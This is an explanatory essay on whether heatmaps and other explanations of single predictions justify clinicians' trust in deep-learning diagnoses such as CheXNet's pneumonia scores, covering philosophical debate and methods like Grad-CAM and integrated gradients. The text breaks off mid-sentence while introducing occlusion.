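# Do explanations of individual cases justify trust in deep-learning predictions in high-stakes settings?

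## What it means to trust a prediction because of its explanation

In deep learning, a program learns a task from many examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Hospitals already use such programs to help read mammograms, flag bleeding in the brain and find lung nodules. Most of these programs give an answer without reasons. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to supply the reasons, in the hope that a doctor who sees why a program gave its answer for one patient can better judge whether to act on it.

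Suppose a patient has a fever and a cough, and a program analyses their chest radiograph. It returns the word "pneumonia", the number 0.91, and a copy of the image with a warm-coloured patch over the lower left lung. The patch is a heatmap, an overlay that marks the regions an explanation method scores as important to the prediction. The doctor must decide whether to start antibiotics, and it is unclear whether the patch gives her a better reason to do so than the word and the number alone.

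### Where the number comes from

The patient in this example is invented, but the program is real. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) described a neural network that takes a frontal chest radiograph and produces a probability of pneumonia along with a heatmap. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps, and the adjustable numbers in those steps are its weights. To train one, developers feed it a radiograph that already has a label, measure how far the output is from the label, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this with many images, in CheXNet's case 98,637, each shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. The labels came from software that searched radiologists' written reports for mentions of disease, so the network learned to predict what a report would mention, which is close to whether the patient had pneumonia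 but not the same thing. *Is a CNN-Transformer Ensemble Worth It When a Chest X-Ray Foundation Model Is Available?* (2026) still uses the same collection of images at the same size.

The network's last step converts a total, z, into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). An output of 0.91 means that z was about 2.3. This output can be read as a 91 per cent chance of disease only if the model is calibrated, which the formula does not guarantee. In a calibrated model, 91 per cent of the films that score 0.91 show the disease.

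CheXNet's training rule in fact pushes the score away from that reading. The quantity that training tries to make small is

L = −w₊ · y · log p − w₋ · (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

where p is the output, y is 1 for a film with the pneumonia label and 0 for any other, w₊ is the share of training films without the label and w₋ the share with it. The two w's keep the rare positive films from drowning in the negative ones. Only about 1.2 per cent of the films in the collection carry the label, so a mistake on a positive film costs roughly eighty times as much as the same mistake on a negative one. Suppose that among films of a certain appearance a fraction q carry the label. The rule then favours the output for which p/(1 − p) = (w₊/w₋) · q/(1 − q). Put in 0.91 for p, and q comes out at about 0.11. A network that had learned this task perfectly would give 0.91 to a film with an 11 per cent chance of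 carrying the label.

Careful developers rescale the confidence scores afterwards. But *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) cites earlier findings that medical imaging models are often overconfident when they are wrong, and notes that most work checks calibration only within a single dataset.

Developers test a network on labelled cases kept out of its training. When these cases come from the same source as the training data, the share it predicts correctly is called the test accuracy. This can be misleadingly high for a rare disease. A program that answered "no pneumonia" to every film in CheXNet's collection would be right almost 99 per cent of the time. Rajpurkar and colleagues therefore reported an F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual cases found. On 420 held-out films, the network scored 0.435 and four radiologists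 averaged 0.387. Each of the five readers, including the network, was scored against the labels of the other four, so the low scores also reflect disagreement among the radiologists.

None of this gives a reason for the 0.91. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, rebuilt CheXNet and counted 6,963,081 adjustable numbers, or weights, in it. Anyone with the file can print all the weights, but no single one stands for "fluid in the lower lobe". Each weight contributes to the output for every X-ray, and its effect depends on the other weights. Under guidelines for older clinical risk scores, researchers should list every factor and its coefficient, and Zech and colleagues call that degree of transparency "fundamentally incompatible with deep learning".

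### What counts as an explanation

The heatmap is a case-level explanation, so it concerns one film and has no direct bearing on the next. A whole-model explanation describes how a model works in general. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from intensive care, where a closer look at a program that predicted deaths in hospital showed that a priest's visit was among the strong predictors. A hospital considering buying the program would want to know that, but a doctor using it would still not know whether a priest's visit had raised her patient's score.

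The heatmap is also post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure computes it after training, for a network that nobody designed to be readable. CheXNet's heatmap is a weighted sum of the network's final feature maps, enlarged to the size of the X-ray. The alternative is a model simple enough to follow directly, such as a small decision tree whose branches a doctor can trace. Developers sometimes claim that larger models are readable too. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, advise treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs proof, because researchers had described one popular component of language networks this way and later tests cast doubt on it.

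Jacovi and Goldberg mainly warn against confusing faithfulness with plausibility. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model used to reach its output, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. A heatmap that highlights a metal marker in the corner of an X-ray may be perfectly faithful, but no radiologist would find it plausible. If the heatmap instead highlights the inflamed part of the lung, it is plausible but may not be faithful. Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, consider a plausible but unfaithful heatmap more worrying, because a doctor cannot tell it from a faithful one by eye. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who already understood what the model did would not need the explanation. They also doubt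 that any explanation of a complex network will be completely faithful, and ask researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness. Written explanations make the problem harder because, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes, a language model's account can be fluent and persuasive while missing the computations that produced the answer.

### Feeling, behaviour and justification

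Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, distinguish trust from reliance. They treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose, and reliance as what the person then does. People often rely on what they trust, as the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did when they left a broken navigation system in charge for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. But a doctor with no time to think may follow a program she doesn't trust, and a doctor who trusts the program may overrule it out of habit.

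Confusing trust with reliance has made the research harder to interpret. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) compares two experiments that both set out to measure trust. In the first, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and they followed the machine's judgement more often when it came with explanations. In the second, people tried to understand an algorithm for university admissions and then filled in a questionnaire, and explanations did not affect their answers. These results don't contradict each other, because the first experiment measured behaviour and the second measured a feeling.

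Neither measurement shows whether the trust was deserved. Justified trust means acting on a prediction with good reason to think it correct. A doctor who always follows a program that is right 95 times in 100 may feel confident and get good results, but she also follows it in the five cases where it is wrong. If she could have done better alone in those cases, she is relying on it too much. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that used a stricter standard, which requires people to distinguish the machine's correct advice from its incorrect advice and act accordingly.

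*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines warranted trust as trust caused by the model's real ability. An experimenter can test for it by making the model worse without telling users and checking whether their trust falls. If the trust came from an attractive screen design, it will stay the same. Similarly, if heatmaps look as convincing for a damaged network as for a sound one, the confidence they inspire doesn't come from the network's ability.

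When mistakes do little harm, as when a phone mislabels a holiday photograph, good average accuracy is enough and nobody needs a reason for the individual case. Pneumonia, however, puts more than a million adults in hospital in the United States each year and kills around 50,000, by the figures Rajpurkar and colleagues cite. A missed case can be fatal, and a false alarm can lead the doctor to pursue the wrong disease. Clinicians seem to trust AI less when patients are sicker. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a survey of only 57 people, 75 per cent expressed trust in AI for stable patients on a ward and 44 per cent for critically ill patients in intensive care.

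A person usually answers for the decision, too. Durak and colleagues note that radiologists stay professionally accountable for their judgements even where legal liability may fall partly on the hospital or the manufacturer. Exceptions include IDx-DR, a program that American regulators authorised in 2018 to screen photographs of the retina without a physician reviewing the result. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (Hanhart and Zohar, 2026) describes the more usual arrangement, in which a clinician signs off on a conclusion that depends a good deal on something she cannot inspect. She therefore needs a reason for accepting it that she can defend as her own.

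### Reasons for the case, or a record over many cases

She might base her trust on the reasons shown for this film, or on the network's record over many films. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues compare the first to believing a physician who cites respected studies, and the second to believing one with a long history of correct diagnoses.

An explanation justifies a doctor's trust in a prediction only if she understands what the network did and it matches what she knows about reading a film. An unfaithful heatmap misrepresents what the network did. A faithful one may still be too coarse. Abgrall and colleagues repeat a common complaint that heatmaps indicate where a model is "looking" and not what it "sees". A highlighted patch over the lower left lung, for example, fits pneumonia, fluid from a failing heart and several other things. Neither kind of heatmap helps a layperson who doesn't know what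 good reasoning about a radiograph would be. A network can also use the right part of the lung and still give the wrong answer.

A model's track record has to come from cases like the one at hand, with correct labels and a measure that captures what the doctor cares about. Zech and colleagues showed how much performance can drop when the first condition fails. They trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and measured its AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it. The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai X-rays (34.2 per cent) than in the NIH ones (1.2 per cent), so ranking X-rays from the two institutions only by where they came from gave an AUC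 of 0.861.

Networks can learn that rule because films carry traces of their origin, such as the metal token that technicians place in the corner. The token is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but has nothing to do with the disease. When the alarm threshold was set at each site to catch about 95 per cent of pneumonia cases, 49 in 100 of the network's alarms were correct at Mount Sinai and about 1 in 100 in Indiana. Much of that gap arose because pneumonia was so rare in the Indiana films, but a doctor there who relied on the Mount Sinai figure would still be badly misled.

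A record on ordinary films also excludes adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong output. Researchers measure accuracy on those inputs separately and call it robust accuracy.

Hanhart and Zohar's deeper objection is that a network's record describes a population while the decision concerns one person, so even an excellent AUC entails nothing about whether the network has classified this patient correctly. But entailment is a high standard. Doctors prescribe drugs based on trials in other people, and a high success rate among similar patients is a good, though fallible, reason to trust a prediction. The objection is stronger when the doctor can't tell which patients this one resembles. The network's score won't help her tell, since a network can return 0.91 for a kind of film that was absent from its training data.

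An explanation could in principle help a user tell which predictions to trust. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues imagine a network that does no better than a coin flip but whose errors follow a pattern. An explanation that reveals the pattern would let the user know when to believe the output, even though the network would be no more accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its decisions about a text by highlighting random meaningful words when the decision is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it, even though the highlights would reflect nothing about how the model worked. But to know that highlighted punctuation is a warning, a user would have to check it against many past cases, so trust in the explanation would itself depend on a track record.

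## The philosophical argument: reasons or a track record

Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about what justifies a doctor in relying on a program she can't inspect. Some hold that a good record of correct predictions, properly tested, is enough. Others hold that a decision about a patient needs reasons, which a record can't supply. People on both sides distrust heatmaps, so the dispute isn't simply between supporters and opponents of explainable AI.

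### Treatments that nobody could explain

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for relying on a track record. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, summarise it before disagreeing with it. London argues that medicine often succeeds without a sound account of causes, by testing associations against results, and that demanding explanations may reduce accuracy or delay useful systems. He concludes that accuracy should come before explanation.

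History supports the premise about causes. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they still can't say with confidence why lithium steadies mood. Convincing theories have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it. In 1950, a surgeon could have given a patient the clear and plausible explanation that taking more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was wrong and that the operation was needlessly mutilating.

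Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, accept the aspirin example but point out that aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they take in new data. This is less of a worry when developers have fixed a program's weights, because the same film then always gets the same output, although the patients and scanners can still change. Véliz and colleagues add that how aspirin works is a natural fact, whereas how an algorithm works depends on people. That is a good reason to expect more of developers, but it doesn't make a well-tested program less likely to be right.

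The comparison with drugs also sets a demanding standard of evidence, because drug trials measure what happens to patients, whereas a network's test accuracy measures only its agreement with labels. Anyone who defends an opaque program by comparing it to aspirin therefore needs a trial of the program in use, and London calls for such trials.

Critics often answer with an example Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. A model trained on hospital records to predict death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals had been sending people with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. Caruana's group preferred a model they could read, so that they could correct the weight it gave to asthma. A defender of track records can reply that the prediction was accurate for patients who received the usual care,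 and that the mistake would have been to use it for a different purpose, such as deciding who could go home. That is true, but somebody has to notice that the prediction doesn't suit the new purpose, and here people noticed by reading a model. The example supports explaining the whole model to developers and hospitals much more than it supports printing a reason beside one patient's score.

### Computational reliabilism

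Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't describe the process. A person with good eyesight can justifiably believe there is a tree ahead without knowing any optics. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applies this view to medical software under the name computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek had developed for computer simulations.

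Durán and Jongsma start with an argument against explanation. Suppose a doctor uses an opaque algorithm, A, and a procedure, P, that produces a heatmap or decision tree to explain it. However attractive P's output is, she needs a reason to believe that it represents what happened inside A. But P may ignore important variables or group cases in a biased way, and she can't see into P any better than into A. If she uses another tool to inspect P, she needs a reason to trust that tool too. Durán and Jongsma conclude that explanation only moves the problem of opacity elsewhere.

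This regress ends once someone tests P from the outside, for instance by altering A and checking whether the heatmaps change. Durán and Jongsma can hardly object to such a test, because they justify trust in A in much the same way. If reliability is enough to justify trust in A, it should be enough for P too. Their argument therefore shows only that an explanation method needs its own track record, which is weaker than the conclusion they draw.

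Their positive proposal uses an imaginary program that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Hospital staff may believe that a dose is right because the program that produced it is reliable. The formal definition compares two probabilities:

P(next results trustworthy | a reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy | earlier results came from luck)

This definition is easy to satisfy. A program that is right 60 per cent of the time is more reliable than a coin that is right 50 per cent of the time, but neither is reliable enough to choose a dose of chemotherapy. The definition makes reliability matter but doesn't specify how reliable a program must be for a hospital to use it.

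Durán and Jongsma list four indicators for judging whether a program is reliable. Developers can check its calculations against known solutions and experimental data, and they can test whether its results come from arbitrary features of the model. The other two indicators are the history of successes and failures and the judgement of experts, which Durán and Jongsma consider especially important in medicine. They accept that reliability may not transfer between hospitals. Watson for Oncology, IBM's program for recommending cancer treatment, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

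Véliz and colleagues noticed that Durán and Jongsma say in one passage that trust does not require transparency and in another that it does. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) answer that their theory is a genuine alternative to transparency, that it yields degrees of trust, and that others may add indicators to the list, such as estimates of a program's uncertainty. They don't resolve the contradiction. They also decline to rank the indicators, so two hospitals could apply the theory to the same evidence and disagree about whether to trust the program.

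Even a justified belief in a prediction doesn't settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a program that reports a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, and both groups would say they were putting safety first. Véliz and colleagues reply that facts and values are harder to separate than this suggests. A program that recommends a course of chemotherapy may contain a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth, and neither doctor nor patient could find it. That is a strong reason to ask what developers designed the program to achieve, which a heatmap on a scan would not show.

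### Ersatz understanding and readable models

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, reject explanations for a different reason. They object to post-hoc explanation, in which developers approximate an opaque model by fitting a second algorithm to its predictions instead of the original data. The second algorithm can't match those predictions perfectly, since a perfect match would leave no difference between the two models. Its account of a prediction may therefore differ from the real reason, and a doctor who accepts it has only what Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding", a false impression that she knows how the model works.

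Babic and colleagues add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation, and that people tend to build misleading stories around whatever explanation they receive. They conclude that regulators should not insist on explanations and should emphasize clinical trials more, at least for riskier devices. They note that doctors often know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe. Doctors are still justified in trusting a drug because a regulator has approved it and other experts have examined it. Yet the paper also reports that most AI devices had reached the American market by showing substantial equivalence to an existing device, usually without a trial. Those devices mostly lacked the kind of evidence that justifies trust in a drug.

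In the same year, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam called it a false hope that current methods could explain decisions about individual patients. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) cite them for the complaint, which Abgrall and colleagues also make, that a heatmap doesn't show which feature mattered. Afroogh, Ahmed and many colleagues, including Ghassemi, write in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) that people fill this gap by assuming the model relied on whatever they themselves would have found important.

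The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin had made similar criticisms in 2019 but drew a different conclusion. She argued that if post-hoc explanations are unreliable, people who make high-stakes decisions should use models they can read. Afroogh and colleagues retell her example of a photograph of a dog, for which an explanation method produced almost the same picture for the label "husky" as for the label "flute". Someone who saw only the husky version might well have taken it as evidence that the network had recognised the dog.

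Rudin's advice is easiest to follow when a readable model is as accurate as an opaque one. Babic and colleagues think this is often true for small tables of patient measurements, but they expect readable models to be less accurate for images and genetic sequences. Mattioli and Pelillo cite work by Rudin and by Christian Herzog as showing that readable models can match the best opaque ones. In *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), Grote compares post-hoc explanation, reliabilism and readable design. He considers readable design the most promising, partly because opacity makes it harder to ensure that a model will work on new patients.

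The answer probably differs from task to task. An opaque network with a heatmap has little advantage over a readable model that is equally accurate. But if the readable model is two percentage points less accurate, it makes 200 more mistakes in every 10,000 films, and patients suffer the consequences. Babic and colleagues would accept some loss of accuracy when a hospital must allocate a limited number of dialysis machines, because fairness there requires a rule that everybody can see in advance.

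Afroogh and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanation defeats itself, but neither half of their argument is convincing. Suppose a simpler model, M₂, explains an opaque model, M₁. They argue that if M₂ is complete and faithful, M₁ was already readable and M₂ was unnecessary. If M₂ is incomplete or unfaithful, a third model must explain how M₂ relates to M₁, which starts an infinite regress. However, a complete account of one prediction would not make the whole network readable. An incomplete explanation can also be useful, just as a weather map helps a pilot despite omitting nearly everything about the atmosphere. A doctor with an imperfect explanation doesn't need a third model to explain the imperfection. She needs to know how large it is and where it occurs, which researchers can measure.

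### The reference-class problem

Hanhart and Zohar object that a track record describes a population, not a patient. Philosophers call a more precise form of this objection the reference-class problem. Any patient belongs to many groups, and a program may have a different success rate in each.

Suppose a program is right on 85 per cent of all chest films, 95 per cent of films from patients under forty, and 70 per cent of films taken at the bedside with a portable machine. A 35-year-old patient who is too ill to leave her bed belongs to all three groups. The hospital could check the program's record on bedside films of patients under forty, but it may have only twenty of those, with fourteen correct predictions, and a sample that small is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 48 to 86 per cent. Adding her fever, her previous illnesses and the make of the scanner would describe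 her better but leave even fewer films, and with enough details there would be no earlier films like hers to check.

This shows that "the program is right 85 per cent of the time" is an incomplete reason for trusting a prediction, because someone must also judge that this patient resembles the patients in the test in the ways that matter. But it is no reason to reject track records in general.

Groups can change over time as well. Véliz and colleagues imagine a program that learns to diagnose severe cancer whenever a scan is doubtful and the patient lives near a toxic factory. The program is right to do so until the factory closes. Five years later, its diagnoses may be leading to unnecessary operations, and doctors will struggle to notice because they can't tell whether a tumour would have been harmless once it has been removed. They think only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment.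 An explanation that named the postcode might also have alerted a doctor who knew about the factory. A record on ordinary cases is even weaker evidence that a program will handle adversarial examples, since an attacker chooses inputs because the program fails on them.

An explanation could help by placing the patient in a more informative group. If it shows that the network relied on the metal token in the corner of the film, the relevant track record is the network's success rate when it relies on the token, which may be poor in a new hospital. Other information can also do this. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a 2020 talk by Ghassemi, describes her view that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because of the population it was trained on. A warning that the training data contained few bedside films would help the doctor without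 explaining the prediction.

### Patients who want to dispute a diagnosis

One argument for reasons is that patients also need them. A patient whom a wrong diagnosis could harm should be able to contest it, and to do so effectively she needs to know its grounds. If an opaque program contributed to the diagnosis, she therefore needs an explanation of the program's output. European law gives people some rights to information about automated decisions, but the argument doesn't depend on those rights.

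Ploug and Holm accept that patients must be able to contest a diagnosis but doubt that this usually requires an explanation of the program. They borrow the philosopher John Passmore's idea that an explanation must resolve what puzzles a particular person. Telling an adult that all men are mortal, for example, doesn't explain why Jones died. Patients who ask why they received a diagnosis may want to know how certain it is, in which case the doctor should describe the program's accuracy and give the reasons for following its advice. They may have expected a different disease and want to know why the doctor ruled it out. Or they may suspect that something has gone wrong, perhaps because the developer has a commercial interest or has never tested the program on people like them. A list of the features that influenced the output answers some of these questions only in part and others not at all.

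A patient who contests a diagnosis usually does so because it doesn't fit what she knows about her own case, and Ploug and Holm think a generated explanation will rarely affect that. A second opinion may help her more. Their claim that current methods don't explain particular outputs is too strong, since a heatmap is computed for one image. One of their own examples also counts against them. A patient hears that a test result is important for her diagnosis, but she knows she never had the test. The explanation gives her a good objection that no accuracy figure could have supplied. This works well for a list of named measurements, but it is hard to imagine a patient raising a similar objection to a coloured patch on an image of her lung.

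### Verification or causes

Afroogh and colleagues want to replace post-hoc explanations for users with verification. Qualified experts would test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, certify how well it performs, and keep checking it. Patients would then rely on the outputs as they rely on paracetamol, which doctors have used safely for decades without fully understanding how it works.

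The proposal combines two kinds of verification. Experts who verify the system as a whole are compiling a track record, and the reference-class problem remains. If they instead verify each prediction, the doctor must read the film herself before accepting the program's answer. That is a sensible safeguard, but it leaves the program less to contribute. It is also impossible for a forecast such as the risk of death within a year, which nobody can check when the decision has to be made.

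Mattioli and Pelillo, by contrast, argue that because medicine aims to change the course of a disease, an explanation should help doctors work out what to change. They add that it should suit the person who receives it, and that researchers should test whether it produces justified trust. A heatmap does not meet their causal standard because it shows only that an area of the image is correlated with the output. They prefer a pneumonia detection system that slightly alters a copy of the patient's X-ray so that the network would give a different diagnosis.

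Their causal standard suits the choice of treatment better than diagnosis. Doctors usually diagnose by reasoning from effects to causes. A white patch on an X-ray is good evidence of pneumonia, but the patch doesn't cause the infection. Similarly, the altered X-ray shows what would change the network's output, which may help a doctor judge that output, but not what would change the patient's lungs. A program that only names the disease can deserve trust without any causal explanation, but one that recommends an operation needs evidence that the operation helps. A randomised trial can supply that evidence even when the mechanism is unknown.

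### The condition an explanation must meet

The two sides disagree less once the question is how much an explanation should change a doctor's confidence. Let R mean that the prediction is right and E that its explanation looks plausible to her. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

P(R | E) = P(E | R) · P(R) / [P(E | R) · P(R) + P(E | not R) · P(not R)]

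Here P(R) is her confidence before she sees the explanation and P(R | E) is her confidence afterwards. The rule is easier to read in terms of odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

odds after = odds before × P(E | R) / P(E | not R)

The odds go up only if the final fraction is greater than 1. An explanation therefore supports a prediction only if it looks plausible more often when the prediction is right than when it is wrong.

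Suppose a model is right 85 per cent of the time and its explanations look plausible for 90 per cent of its correct predictions. The value of a plausible explanation depends on how often wrong predictions also come with one. The table compares the results for 1,000 cases if explanations look plausible for 80 per cent of wrong predictions and if they look plausible for only 30 per cent.

| | Plausible in 80% of wrong cases | Plausible in 30% of wrong cases |
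|---|---|---|
| Prediction right, explanation plausible | 765 | 765 |
| Prediction wrong, explanation plausible | 120 | 45 |
| Prediction right, explanation implausible | 85 | 85 |
| Prediction wrong, explanation implausible | 30 | 105 |
| Chance of being right after a plausible explanation | 86% | 94% |
| Chance of being right after an implausible explanation | 74% | 45% |

With the less selective explanations, a plausible one raises the doctor's confidence from 85 to about 86 per cent, which would hardly ever change a decision. With the more selective ones, a plausible explanation raises her confidence to about 94 per cent, and an implausible one means the prediction is more likely to be wrong than right. If every explanation looked plausible, seeing one would not change her confidence.

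A calibrated score for the individual film can replace the starting figure of 85 per cent. If that score were 60 per cent, a plausible explanation would raise it to about 63 per cent in one case and 82 per cent in the other. A hospital should also count missed cases of disease and false alarms separately, because an explanation may expose one kind of error but not the other.

The explanation must also add to what the doctor already knows. Afroogh and colleagues describe radiologists who have found a lesion on a mammogram and must decide whether to take a tissue sample. A good heatmap highlights the lesion they have already found. It looks plausible whether the lesion is malignant or harmless, so it can't help them decide. A useful explanation would help separate right from wrong predictions among cases that otherwise look the same to the doctor.

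As with Jacovi and Goldberg's highlighted punctuation, these percentages have to come from a count over many past cases. But sometimes the doctor's own knowledge can replace the count. If an explanation points to a small collection of fluid that she had overlooked, she can look again and see it. This gives her a reason, independent of the explanation method's record, to believe the diagnosis.

She would have that reason even if the network had ignored the fluid and reached its answer another way. So an explanation can help a reader even when it is unfaithful. It can also help her catch a mistake by directing her to a healthy area where the network has reported disease.

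A faithful explanation can also be useless for judging a particular case. If a network examines the correct part of the lung in every film, an accurate heatmap will look much the same whether the network is right or wrong. Even showing people exactly how a model works may not help. In an experiment cited in Ghassemi's talk, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, some people could see the exact formula behind a model's predictions and others saw no explanation. Those who saw the formula were less likely to catch the model's obvious errors.

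## How explanations of single predictions are produced

Two heatmaps can look alike but measure different things. A highlighted patch over the lower left lung may mark pixels where a small change would alter the model's score, a region whose removal would lower that score, or an area that strongly activated a learned feature. A doctor who doesn't know which of these the patch marks can't tell how it relates to the diagnosis.

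Most explanation methods are post-hoc, which means that the network can make its prediction without the explanation shown to the doctor. CheXNet, for example, still returns 0.91 without its heatmap. A built-in explanation consists of quantities that the network has to calculate to reach its prediction, so the network cannot make the prediction without them.

### Heatmaps from gradients

A gradient is a slope. For one pixel of the radiograph, it measures how fast the network's total, z, would change if that pixel became slightly brighter and all the others stayed the same. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used these slopes to replace a complicated network with a straight-line approximation that holds only close to one image:

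z ≈ w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, where wᵢ = ∂z/∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, wᵢ is the slope for that pixel, and b is a constant. The heatmap shows the absolute value of each wᵢ. The computer finds all the slopes in one backward pass through the network, using the same arithmetic that adjusts the weights during training.

For the radiograph with a score of 0.91, this yields 50,176 slopes, one for each pixel of the 224 by 224 image. The doctor sees scattered bright dots, perhaps denser over the lower left lung. A bright dot means that a small change to that pixel would change z. It doesn't mean that the pixel helped raise z to 2.3, and without the slope's sign she can't tell whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score.

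An input can contribute to a network's output even when small changes to that input have no effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a small network with one input, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient-based explanation attributes none of the output to x, even though x is the only input. For the same reason, a white patch could be dark on the heatmap if it has already raised the network's score as far as it can.

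The speckle is a separate problem. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that slopes can swing sharply between two images that look identical to a person. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image many times and average the heatmaps:

smoothed map = (1/n) × [M(x + noise₁) + … + M(x + noiseₙ)]

SmoothGrad averages the plain gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image. Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the brightness range worked well, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Smilkov and colleagues judged this by eye because there was no correct heatmap to compare with, and they conceded that the network might have relied on the scattered pixels in the plain map. SmoothGrad is therefore designed to make a map more plausible, and a separate test is needed to show whether the map is also more faithful to the network.

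Colouring the map also involves choices. A few extreme slopes can leave the rest of the map almost black unless the software caps them. Some methods multiply each slope by the pixel's brightness, which sharpens the picture but hides every pixel with the value 0. Air looks black on a chest film, so if the software codes black as 0, such a map can't highlight the dark band of air beside a collapsed lung, however much the network depends on it.

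Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with the flat slope by measuring slopes along a whole path. The path starts at a baseline image x′, usually all black, and brightens steadily until it reaches the real image x:

contributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the network's output and α is the fraction of the path covered. The integral is the average slope along the path. In the one-input example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so the average is ½. The contribution is therefore 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole output. The contributions of all the inputs add up to the output for the image minus the output for the baseline. If CheXNet returned 0.02 for a black rectangle, the contributions of all the pixels in the radiograph would add up to 0.91 − 0.02 = 0.89.

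That sum is exact, but it accounts for the difference between this film and an all-black image, while the doctor wants to know what distinguishes this lung from a healthy one. Any black pixel gets a contribution of zero because it doesn't differ from the baseline. A different baseline would give a different heatmap for the same prediction.

Sundararajan and colleagues also require that two networks with the same output for every possible input receive the same explanation, even if they work differently inside. Some older methods, which pass the score backwards through the layers using special rules, don't meet this requirement. The requirement is reasonable if an explanation should describe how the output depends on the image. Someone who wants to know how the network carried out the calculation may instead want the explanations to differ when the calculations do.

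The smooth patch in the opening example comes from neither of these pixel-by-pixel methods. CheXNet's last convolutional layer, the last one that keeps track of position, produces 1,024 feature maps. Each is a grid of 7 by 7 numbers that records how strongly one learned pattern responds in each part of the film. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, turn such maps into a heatmap in two steps:

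aₖ = average over all grid cells of ∂z/∂Aₖ(cell)

heat(cell) = ReLU[a₁A₁(cell) + a₂A₂(cell) + …]

Aₖ is feature map k, and aₖ is its weight, which is large if a stronger response anywhere in that map would raise the pneumonia score. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Suppose there were only two feature maps, with weights 0.6 and −0.5. In a cell over the lower left lung, the maps have values 4 and 1, so the heat is 0.6 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.9. In a cell over the heart, they have values 1 and 3, which gives −0.9, and ReLU turns this into 0. The doctor sees a warm patch on the lung and nothing on the heart. The heart region counted against pneumonia, but it would look the same to her if it had made no difference.

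CheXNet uses class activation mapping, an older technique that takes its weights directly from the network's final layer. Selvaraju and colleagues show that for a network of this design the two techniques agree, apart from a constant factor and the ReLU. In such a network, z is exactly the average of the 49 weighted sums plus a constant, so the heatmap does break down the last step of the calculation, but not the many steps before it. Each cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2 per cent of the film, and its number also depends on pixels well outside that square. The patch has smooth edges because the 7 by 7 grid has been enlarged.

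The colours also don't show how likely the network rates a diagnosis, because software usually rescales each map so that its highest value gets the warmest colour. A film that scores 0.05 can then have a patch as bright as one on a film that scores 0.91. The software can also draw a Grad-CAM map for any diagnosis on the list, including one the network rates as very unlikely.

### Covering parts of the image

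Perturbation methods don't need access to the network's insides. They change the input and record what happens to the output. In the simplest version, occlusion, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and noted the probability of the correct label at each position:

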